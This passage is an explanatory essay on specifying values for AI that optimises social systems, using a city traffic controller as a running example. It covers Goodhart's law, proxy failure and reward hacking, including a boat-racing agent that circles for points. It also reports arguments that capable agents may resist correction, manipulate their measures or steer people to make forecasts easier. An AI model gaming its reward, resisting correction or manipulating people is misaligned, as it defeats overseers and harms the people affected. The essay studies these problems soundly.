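# Specifying values for AI that optimises social systems, and how proxy objectives fail

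## What does it mean to let an AI optimise a social system?

Value specification means turning what people value into an objective, a set of constraints or a procedure that an AI system can follow. The problem comes up wherever software makes decisions that affect many people at once, such as timing traffic lights, ordering the posts in a news feed or helping decide who gets a loan. Such software needs a target it can calculate, like average delay or the number of clicks. What people want from a road network or a news feed is much harder to calculate, and usually nobody has written it down in full. Designers therefore tell the system to optimise a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the *true objective*, which is what the people concerned want from the system.

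Suppose a city gives one learning system control of its traffic signals, its speed limits and the routes that navigation apps recommend. The council must give the system a goal that a computer can score, which rules out "better traffic". "Less delay" is closer, but the council must still decide whose delay counts and how to weigh it against noise, crashes and the ease of crossing the street.

### How the controller learns

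Engineers would most likely build the controller with reinforcement learning, in which a program (the *agent*) learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator first. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation (the *state*) and picks an *action*. A formula called the *reward function* then turns the result into a number, the *reward*. The agent picks actions using a rule called its *policy*, which is unrelated to public policy. Training adjusts this rule to increase the total reward.

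*Unicorn* (2025) presents a design for controlling traffic signals across a whole network. The state consists of lane-by-lane measurements that cameras or induction loops (wire coils under the road) can supply. The actions are a fixed list of signal phases, each a set of green lights that never gives two conflicting streams of traffic the right to go at once. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports that rewards in this field typically reflect delay, queues or throughput (the number of vehicles that get through).

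Written out, training pushes up this quantity:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways traffic might unfold. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the controller acts every 30 seconds, a reward one hour away has about 30% of the weight of a reward now, and a reward one day away has almost none.

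Something close to the speed-limit part of the city's controller already exists. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, describe a system that went live in March 2024 on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. It sets the limits on 67 overhead signs. Each sign has its own agent, and all the agents share one policy. Every 30 seconds an agent receives the average speed and density of traffic near its own sign and near the next sign upstream, together with the limit that its downstream neighbour is about to post. It then chooses 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. Its reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

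$$r = w_a r_a + w_s r_s + w_m r_m$$

The adaptability term $r_a$ penalises a high limit in congested traffic, and the mobility term $r_m$ favours a high limit when the road is clear. The safety term $r_s$ favours a smooth series of reductions as drivers approach a queue. None of them measures crashes, so even the safety term is a proxy. Crashes are presumably too rare to teach an agent much at 30-second intervals, so the designers rewarded a pattern of limits that ought to prevent them, and used crash records to evaluate the working system. The weights also reflect a value judgement, since they set how much speed a given amount of smoothness is worth.

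Other values were set as rules outside the reward. The American manual on traffic signs allows a drop of at most 10 miles per hour between successive signs that warn of a slowdown. The traffic management centre also wanted posted limits to stay near real traffic speeds, so that staff could easily explain them to motorists. This ruled out some more unusual ways of dissolving stop-and-go waves. Software enforces these rules whatever the policy recommends. On signs with the ordinary 70 mph maximum, the software left the policy's choice unchanged about 98% of the time over the whole day, but only 86.5% of the time in the eastbound rush hour.

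### What the proxy leaves out

One junction in the imaginary city handles 1,000 cars and 300 pedestrians an hour. A new timing plan saves each car 10 seconds and makes each pedestrian wait 40 seconds longer. If the reward function relies on the induction loops already in the road, which register only vehicles, it records a gain of 10,000 seconds an hour. But pedestrians lose 12,000 seconds, so with one person in each car, the people at the junction lose 2,000 seconds overall. The reward function leaves out pedestrians' waiting time even though nobody decided that pedestrians matter less.

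Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) express the general situation in symbols in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Every possible state $s$ of a system has a true value $G(s)$ and a measured value $M(s)$, and whoever runs the system can act only on $M$. A difference between the two that affects what the system does is a *misspecification*. If optimising $M$ improves $M$ but leaves $G$ the same or worse, the result is *proxy failure*. In learning agents this is usually called *reward hacking*, where the agent scores well on its reward function through behaviour its designers did not want.

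How much a misspecification matters depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard and how widely a system searches for actions that raise its proxy. An engineer who compares three timing plans and keeps the one with the least delay applies little pressure. People who knew about pedestrians designed all three plans, so none is likely to be outrageous. A learning agent can try millions of combinations that no engineer would have proposed, and nothing steers it away from the outrageous ones unless the reward or the constraints rule them out. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the subject especially critical for AI for this reason.

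Engineers sometimes choose a reward for sensible technical reasons that are unrelated to what people at a junction want. One of the signal controllers compared in *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) has a single reward function because its designers wanted fewer settings to tune. The designers of another emphasised clear definitions of state and reward because these make training stable and quick to converge.

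### Why a road network is harder than an engine

A road network is a *socio-technical system*, in which people, institutions and machines all behave in ways that depend on one another. Drivers, for example, change their habits when the council changes how the network runs. This makes the council's job harder in several ways than tuning an engine.

People in a city want different things from its roads. A haulier wants a fast ring road, a parent wants a safe crossing outside the school, and a shopkeeper may be happy with slow traffic. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) point out in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that most technical work on aligning AI with human values has dealt with one person and one system. A city needs *aggregation*, a way of combining many people's differing values into one objective or decision. The existing road network isn't neutral either. Gabriel and Ghazavi recall that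 planners in Atlanta deliberately routed Interstate 20 as a boundary between white and Black neighbourhoods. A controller that only minimised delay on such a network would treat that boundary as fixed.

People also respond to the controller. The Nashville team had to guess how many drivers would obey the posted limits, and trained its policy on the assumption that 5% would. Those drivers also slow the cars behind them, so the limits affect more than 5% of traffic. A fixed percentage is a reasonable starting point for a motorway, but in a city, a street that the controller speeds up may attract new traffic, and people may eventually choose where to live and work based on the new travel times.

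Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, uses "feedback" for this effect of a system's recent states and actions on its later course. He gives the example of jaywalking, a concept that did not exist until cars took over the roads about a century ago. Such changes take years, so a controller that gives almost no weight to tomorrow's traffic will not take account of them, and a simulator whose residents never move house could not represent them.

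Sensors also miss some of what matters. Gilbert observes that driving is mostly a means to other activities, such as working, shopping and seeing friends. The controller's data cover only the trips people make. If an elderly resident stops visiting a friend because the crossing has become frightening, the data don't record the lost visit, and the council's dashboard may even show the missing trip as slightly less congestion.

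### Where AI already does this work

Traffic signals are the closest real example, though learned control of them is more advanced in research than in practice. The prevailing practice is actuated control, in which simple rules extend or end a green phase when a detector registers traffic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) warns that researchers often compare learned controllers mainly with fixed timetables, a weaker baseline, and that several problems remain before learned control is ready for real roads. Claims of large improvements over "existing" signals therefore deserve some suspicion until the reader knows which type of signal was used for comparison.

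Feed ranking has been in use for much longer. Clicks and watch time are popular targets because they are easy to measure, but Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues argue in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) that they often leave out users' wellbeing or work against it. Public bodies and firms also use learned models to allocate health care, education and credit. Gabriel and Ghazavi warn that such models can compound disadvantage while hiding where it came from.

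The Flash Crash of 2010 shows how quickly automated systems can disrupt a market. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and set off a feedback loop that wiped a trillion dollars off share values in minutes. None of the traders' programs had the state of the whole market as its objective.

### From monetary policy to machine learning

Economists and social scientists ran into the problem with proxies well before computer scientists had learning agents. In 1970 the British economist Charles Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett examined whether the quantity of money in the economy gave advance notice of changes in output and prices. The relationship at first looked quite stable, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018), which suggested that policymakers could restrain prices by holding down the money supply.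 By 1975 Goodhart had come to doubt this. He wrote in a paper on British monetary management that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, he calls the remark "a throwaway line in a speech" that has made him better known than his serious articles have.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart and independently of him, as *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) acknowledges. Campbell's law holds that the more officials rely on a number to make social decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. He had in mind cases like Texarkana, where schools paid contractors according to their pupils' gains in test scores and the contractors taught the answers to the test. Campbell's law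 is about people under pressure, whereas Goodhart's remark applies even when nobody cheats, so the traffic controller could make a good statistic unreliable even if every driver were honest.

Most people now quote a shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in 1997 in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the audit of British universities, adapting a similar line by Keith Hoskin. It is an excellent slogan but too strong if taken literally, because a measure used as a target can lose some accuracy and still be worth having. In the simplest of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the true objective still improves, but by less than the proxy indicates.

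In computing, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had raised the same worry in 1960. He wrote that people who give a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". AI researchers began studying the problem seriously in the mid-2010s, once their agents were exploiting reward functions in practice. Gabriel and Ghazavi trace the list of concrete problems, including reward hacking, to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and co-authors. In the same year, Amodei and Jack Clark described an agent they had trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It circled endlessly, collecting points, without finishing the race. Manheim and Garrabrant explicitly linked such cases to Goodhart's law in 2018, and in 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues quoted Strathern's sentence as common knowledge in a survey of machine-learning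 safety.

### Three questions that people run together

The city's controller might keep cars in a side street waiting at a red light for ten minutes. The council may not have known that the residents minded. Or it may have known, but based the reward on average delay across the whole city, which one quiet street hardly affects. Or the reward may have penalised long waits heavily, but the side street was nearly always empty in the simulator, so the agent never learned to respond to a queue there.

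These cases look the same to drivers, but each needs a different repair. The council would have to ask the residents, rewrite the reward, or retrain and test the agent. It can partly check which case it faces by calculating the reward the controller earns on the real streets. A high reward alongside angry residents suggests that the objective is wrong. A low reward suggests that the policy does not achieve the objective it was given, although it can also mean that the agent is not very good yet.

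Whether a trained system pursues its written objective is a separate research problem. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that a system's written objective can differ from the one it pursues. One cause they give is that a system may break its main goal into smaller goals, which then steer its actions in place of the main one. The boat in the racing game did pursue its written objective, and it failed because the reward function was faulty.

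Value specification means working out, before training, what people value and whether the written objective captures it. Gabriel and Ghazavi show why an accurate record of people's wishes may not be enough. Instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. Drivers, for example, may well prefer a shortcut past a primary school. Gilbert rejects the assumption that there is an underlying definition of the good for engineers to encode, because new technology changes the activities that people are trying to evaluate, much as the car changed what a street was for. He is probably right that no council could settle its true objective once and for all before switching the controller on, but it can still write part of the objective at the start. Residents already know that they do not want to be run over, so the council can include that on the first day and keep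 asking them about the rest.

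## Why does a good measure fail once an AI optimises it?

Even a council that keeps asking its residents what they want has to give the controller some measure in the meantime, and it will naturally pick one that has worked well so far. Unfortunately, a measure can track what people want across ordinary cases and still give its highest score to a bad one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers from a language model. The same numbers work for three signal timing plans:

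| Plan | How often the system comes up with it | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60% true value and 40% an irrelevant factor on which plan C scores very well. Across ordinary plans, the correlation between the proxy and true value is 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so a council that tested the proxy on a sample of them would probably be satisfied with it. But plan C has the highest proxy score and the lowest true value of the three plans.

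With the same proxy, the damage depends on how hard the system searches. A plan picked at random has an average true value of 0.74. If the system draws five plans and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the average rises to 0.84, because it usually draws plan A and seldom draws plan C. If it draws 100, plan C turns up 87% of the time and the average drops to 0.47.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms that produce this kind of failure. The mechanisms often occur together, but they have different causes and require different fixes.

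In *regressional* Goodhart, the cause is ordinary noise. Suppose the council simulates 1,000 timing plans, and each plan's score $M$ is its true saving $G$ plus a random error. The plan at the top of the list probably has a good true saving, but it has probably had a lucky error too. If savings and errors both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with a mean of zero, the expected true saving for a plan with score $m$ is

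$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, m$$

where $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the variances of the savings and the errors. With equal variances this is $m/2$, however high the score. A plan that appears to save 40 seconds per trip will save 20 on average.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. It is also the mildest of the four. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it seemingly the easiest to beat, because the council can use Bayes' rule to mark down high scores. If the errors in the plans' scores are all normally distributed with the same spread, this doesn't change the plans' order. The winning plan will do worse than its score suggests, but the council will still have made the best available choice.

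*Extremal* Goodhart is more dangerous. Optimisation pushes the system into situations where nobody has checked the proxy, as happened with plan C. Suppose the council has only seen waits of up to 90 seconds, and has found that annoyance rises roughly in proportion to the length of the wait. It therefore tells the controller to minimise total waiting time. If the true harm of waiting $w$ seconds is $w + w^2/600$, counting seconds understates the harm of a 30-second wait by only about 5%, but understates the harm of a ten-minute wait by half. The controller will keep one driver waiting for ten minutes to save 21 drivers 30 seconds each, because this reduces total waiting time by 30 seconds, although the true harm to the one driver is nearly twice the benefit to the others.

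Manheim and Garrabrant call this *model insufficiency*, because the council fitted too simple a formula to a limited range. The relationship can also change abruptly, which they call a *change in regime*. For example, longer green phases let more cars through because less time is lost to changeovers. But once the queue on the red side fills its street and blocks the junction behind it, a longer green makes traffic worse. According to *Embedded Agency*, such sharp changes are harder to anticipate than the steady effect of noise.

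*Causal* Goodhart happens when a system acts on the world in a way that breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Road sensors normally register delay when congestion slows the cars passing over them. If the controller sends cars down side streets without sensors, the measured delay falls while the congestion remains. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as intervening on an intermediary, a step in the chain that connects the goal to the measure. Altering the sensor readings directly would be a cruder version of the same failure.

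In a third version, the measure and the goal share a cause. Light traffic brings both short delays and clean air, so short delays are a fair sign of clean air. If the controller holds the number of cars constant all day, the remaining variation in delay is a poor guide to air quality. The air may well be cleaner than before, but cutting delays further won't make it any cleaner. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar hypothetical case for language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model that learned to predict people's ratings might reward length, and a system trained on those predictions would write longer answers that were no better.

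*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with aims of its own. Suppose the council always accepts the highest-scoring street design. A developer can choose to submit only designs whose high scores come partly from a flaw that also steers drivers past its shopping centre. The flaw and the developer's profit may be unrelated across all possible designs, but they are correlated among the designs the council sees, so the council serves the developer's interests when it chooses the highest score.

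If the council pays drivers to give up rush-hour trips, some will claim for trips they never intended to make. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *cobra effect*, after a story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A capable AI could also manipulate its own measure. The models in the *Scaling Laws* experiments were too weak to do this, and *Scaling Laws* cautions against extrapolating its results to stronger models.

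John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that a single process, which they call proxy failure, underlies failures of this kind in neuroscience, economics, ecology and machine learning. It needs a goal, an imperfect proxy for that goal, and some form of reward or selection based on the proxy. They argue that these conditions create a pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. The Texarkana schools fit this description, with a good education as the goal and test scores as the proxy.

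John and colleagues add that the failure is often only partial, and other pressures can work against it. For example, an examiner who changes the questions every year makes it harder to teach to the test. Their account also fits the council's list of 1,000 simulated plans less well, because choosing from the list doesn't make the simulator less accurate. It only leads the council to expect too much of the plan it picks. The account is therefore more useful for finding where a proxy might fail than for predicting how badly, which depends on the size of the errors and on what the proxy leaves out.

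### When very large errors are possible

The rule of one half depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never happen. Suppose the true savings and the ordinary errors each have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, but one simulation in a thousand also has a bug that adds 100 seconds to the score. A plan that scores 40 is almost certainly free of the bug, so the council can still expect a true saving of 20 seconds. A plan that scores 100 almost certainly has the bug, because true savings and ordinary errors alone would hardly ever add up to 100. Without the bug its score would be zero, so the council should expect it to save nothing.

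A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If a measure's error, the gap between the measure and the goal, has a much heavier tail than the goal, an extreme score is mostly evidence of an extreme error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of this error. It distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a *strong* one, under which it is harmful.

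*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also covers a *benign* case, in which the goal has a heavier tail than the measure's errors. An extreme score then usually reflects an extremely good result. If a few timing plans are ten times better than the rest and the simulator's errors are modest, the council should search as widely as it can.

Optimising a measure does harm only if whatever raises the score also tends to take something away from the goal. Large errors in the measure are not enough. If the errors are unrelated to the goal, plans that score above any given level are on average at least as good as plans chosen at random, however large the errors are.

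*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined how error tails affect the training of language models on human feedback. Developers train a *reward model* to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to score well on those predictions. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base policy, here the model before this stage. If the reward model's errors have light tails, the best policies can reach arbitrarily high true value as the penalty is relaxed. If the errors have heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base policy, even with the penalty.

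Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, which is reassuring about the models they tested. But they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed error, because heavy tails are common in the real world.

### When the objective leaves something out

Scarcity is one reason why a rising score can take something away from the goal. Suppose the city has a budget of 100 to divide among car travel, bus travel, safe crossings and quiet streets. If $s_i$ is the amount spent on good $i$, let the residents' true utility be

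$$U = \sqrt{s_1} + \sqrt{s_2} + \sqrt{s_3} + \sqrt{s_4}$$

Because of the square roots, each extra unit spent on a good adds less utility than the last. Equal shares of 25 give the highest possible utility, 20. Now suppose the council leaves quiet streets out of the controller's objective because it can't measure them. The controller spends nothing on them and 33.3 on each of the other goods. The proxy rises from 15 to 17.3, but true utility falls from 20 to 17.3.

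Residents could probably live with a loss of 13%. But if logarithms replace the square roots, the loss can grow without limit. As spending on quiet streets approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards negative infinity, while the other three goods together gain less than 0.9 from the money the controller moves to them.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general theorem about such losses. In its model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, and people want more of each. The designer gives a robot a proxy objective that rises with some of these attributes but omits at least one. A constraint function $C$ limits which states are feasible. Because $C$ increases with every attribute, raising one attribute at that limit requires lowering another. The robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

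The theorem concerns the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as some utility level $u$:

$$\{\, s : C(s) \leq 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \geq u \,\}$$

If this set is *compact* for every $u$, optimising any incomplete objective eventually drives true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Compact here means roughly that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some $u$, the robot can push some incomplete objective to its limit while true utility keeps returning to at least $u$.

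The budget example makes it possible to see why the theorem needs each of its assumptions:

- **Scarcity.** With an unlimited budget, the controller could spend more on the other three goods without taking anything from quiet streets.
- **An incomplete objective.** If the proxy included all four square roots, the controller would choose equal shares.
- **Optimisation to the end.** A controller that moved a single unit out of quiet streets and then stopped would cost the residents about a thousandth of a point.
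- **Compactness.** If utility were simply the total amount spent, any division of the budget would be worth 100, and starving quiet streets would cost nothing overall. Diminishing returns rule this out. So can rising costs, if each further improvement in a good takes more and more of the budget.
- **A low enough floor.** With square roots, a good that receives nothing contributes zero, so the loss stops at 2.7 points. The logarithm has no such floor. (Strictly, the theorem requires a utility defined for all real numbers, which excludes the logarithm, but the loss works in the same way.)

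Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The objective includes only the first two. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. They try every pair of attributes as the objective, and each pair eventually produces a loss of true utility.

The theorem holds for any optimisation method, but it describes only where the process ends if nobody intervenes. It doesn't estimate how long the early gains last.

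### Correcting the objective along the way

Those early gains can be worth having. Imagine a city that has favoured cars for decades and spends 85 on car travel and 5 on each of three other goods, which gives its residents a utility of 15.9. A new council gives the controller an objective that covers only the three neglected goods. As money moves out of car travel, utility rises until it reaches 20, when every share is 25. If the controller continues until it has cut car travel to nothing, utility falls to 17.3. The residents are still better off than they were at the start, but the council would have done better to stop the controller when the shares were equal.

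Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turn this idea into a procedure. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of the scarce resource spent on it:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

In the budget example this is $1/(2\sqrt{s_i})$, which is 0.22 for a good that receives 5 and 0.05 for one that receives 85. The designer puts the most sensitive attributes into the objective, lets the robot run briefly, looks at the result and chooses again. If the objective can include $J$ attributes, each round is a true improvement until the top $J+1$ sensitivities are equal. If the council's objective can include three goods, that happens exactly when the shares are equal.

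The guarantee has several conditions. The robot must be *efficient*, meaning it reduces an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for the attributes in its objective. Because a wasteful robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score, the only safe response is to switch it off at once. The robot must also change the world slowly relative to how quickly people react, and it must not prevent them from changing its objective.

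The designer in the model also sees the whole state of the world at every round and knows what people care about most. A real council would hear quickly about some effects, such as long waits at a crossing, but it might not learn for years that families were moving away from a noisy street. By then the controller could have gone well past the point where the council should have stepped in.

Another remedy is to forbid changes to anything the objective omits. If the controller must keep spending on quiet streets at 25, and the proxy values the other goods correctly, every gain in the proxy is a true gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when there are many such attributes and some are unknown.

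In theory, the two remedies work best together. In each round, the robot trades off only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and leaves all other attributes unchanged. Given diminishing returns and a suitably smooth model, this procedure leads to the best possible state, even though no single objective includes more than two attributes.

### Could any proxy be safe to optimise?

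Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that would need no such supervision. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the two are *unhackable*, and a system that improves its proxy score can never make the true result worse.

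One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe. A higher proxy score means at least one more of those two rooms is clean, which makes up for the kitchen being left dirty. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two clean.

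Even the two-room proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a randomly chosen half of days, has an average proxy score of 0.5. One that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0. The first robot's true value is 0.5 and the second's is 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a system can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the weights set by the reward function. Outside those two cases, the weights differ enough that some small change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other, and a system that can use any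 policy is free to make that change.

The outlook is better when the choice of policies is limited. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies there is at least one useful unhackable pair of reward functions. The council could approve a dozen complete timing plans and let the controller choose only among those. The council's own proxy might still be unsafe, but engineers could test all twelve plans and ask residents whether the proxy ranks any of them in the wrong order.

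Unhackability is a very demanding standard. A proxy fails it by misranking a single pair among millions of policies, even if no real system would ever come close to using either one. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is conservative. They also cite earlier simulation experiments in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, but not in the other four, where the proxies were also imperfect.

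Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that hackability does not show whether a system's final policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. They propose comparing the result with the *baseline value*, the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. By that standard, the controller that took the car-heavy city from 15.9 to 17.3 did some good, even though it fully optimised an incomplete objective. To define catastrophe, they add a much lower reference point, the value of a world whose course is unrelated to what people want. Performance is more catastrophic the closer it comes to that point, because the system has undone more of the benefits of past human effort.

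### Does optimisation need a limit?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a "principled limit" on optimisation. They argue that developers cannot write down everything they want, and that training does not fully achieve even what they do write down, because models, data and computing power are finite. Whether these two gaps are harmless depends on their tails, meaning how likely very large errors are. Developers cannot calculate the tails without a mathematical description of the true goal, so nobody can know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm.

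Maier and colleagues add that capable agents will tend to protect themselves and resist correction whatever their goals are, so passing that point may be irreversible. They suggest stopping training early or restricting models' capacity.

Another theoretical paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, gives this argument some support. It concludes that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising its proxy unless designers specify that proxy with an astronomical amount of information. It also proves what it calls Goldilocks' law, which states that, under a technical condition, any amount of information is enough to specify a proxy that improves on the present state of affairs, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. With the three timing plans, the proxy likewise helped a system that drew five plans and harmed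 one that drew 100.

The weakest step in Maier and colleagues' argument is from the existence of a gap to the claim that it is harmful. Every trained system falls short of its objective to some extent, including many useful ones. Maier and colleagues call the harmful regime a "plausible default" because the gap can grow in many directions that the objective does not constrain. That worry is reasonable, but it is a judgement about real systems that the theorems do not establish. The researchers also say their results on tails cover only specific families of distributions.

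Researchers may be able to learn about the tails of a measure's errors without writing down the true goal, as Kwa and colleagues did for reward models. If a score has light tails and its errors are unrelated to the goal, the errors must have light tails too. This inference holds only for outputs like those they sampled, so the measure could still fail if optimisation led a system to very different outputs.

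Without knowing the point where optimisation becomes harmful, nobody can be sure that a particular limit is low enough. Restricting a model's capacity also makes it worse at achieving its written objective, which widens one of the gaps Maier and colleagues began with.

Maier and colleagues' case for a cap on what an agent can do is strongest when the agent could prevent people from correcting it, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's procedure would then fail. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers dispute whether capable agents would inevitably seek to preserve themselves and gain resources. If capable agents would do this, limiting what they can do makes sense even without knowing exactly how capable an agent must be to become dangerous.

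If the council can switch a traffic controller off, capping how fast the controller changes the city is more important than capping how well it optimises. The council can find out how long residents take to notice a change and complain about it, and use that to limit the pace of change.

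## What is different when people react to the system?

A council has to allow for more than how long residents take to complain. Once the controller is running, drivers respond to its forecasts, learn which behaviour it rewards and get in one another's way. Over the years, they may also come to want different things from their streets. Running the controller can therefore make an initially accurate proxy inaccurate.

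### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose the controller forecasts how many cars will use a bridge each hour, counted in hundreds, and gives the approach roads more green time when the forecast is high. Extra green time attracts extra drivers. If $f$ is the published forecast and $y$ is the average number of cars that turn up, let

$$y = 10 + 0.5f$$

In this example, turnout is 10 plus half the council's forecast. The council first forecasts 10, and 15 turn up. It refits the forecast to the new data and publishes 15, and 17.5 turn up. It then publishes 17.5, and 18.75 turn up. Each round halves the gap between turnout and 20. A forecast of 20 would be correct, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20, so refitting would not change it.

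Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's settings, $\ell$ is its error on a case $z$, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases that arises when the model with settings $\theta$ is in use. In the bridge example, the only setting is the forecast, and its stable value is 20.

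Economists argued about this long before machine learning. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it causes.

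Refitting won't necessarily find that forecast. Drivers often avoid a road they expect to be busy, so a forecast of heavy traffic can reduce the traffic. If $y = 50 - 1.5f$, a forecast of 20 again comes true, but a forecast of 18 leads to an outcome of 23. Refitting then gives a forecast of 23, which leads to 15.5, and a forecast of 15.5 leads to 26.75. Each new forecast is further from 20 than the last. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable point if the error function is suitably curved and smooth and the data respond weakly enough to the model. For a simple average like this one, "weakly enough" means that the outcome moves by less than one unit for each unit of forecast.

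The council could also correct its forecast more cautiously by moving only halfway towards each new result, which would take it from 18 to 20.5 and then to 19.9. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence to stability for a broad class of methods that learn as data arrive, namely those whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

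Stability concerns only the accuracy of the forecasts. At the first bridge, the forecast error falls to zero while traffic rises to 2,000 cars an hour, but the traffic counts cannot show whether anyone living nearby wanted the extra traffic. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at such a point never contradict the model, even if a much better one exists.

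They also distinguish *learning*, which means fitting present conditions, from *steering*, which means moving people towards conditions that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 75%. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast has a lower error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If the council rewarded its controller for accurate forecasts, the controller could similarly gain by making residents' habits more rigid.

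The basic theory assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever it is in use. This is reasonable for tomorrow's route choices but not for slower changes such as moving house. Later versions of the theory allow for delayed effects.

### Drivers who learn the rules

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas raised a similar objection to the models that governments used to compare public policies. Economists had fitted these models to how households and firms behaved under past policies. But people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relationships that the models treat as fixed. This became known as the Lucas critique.

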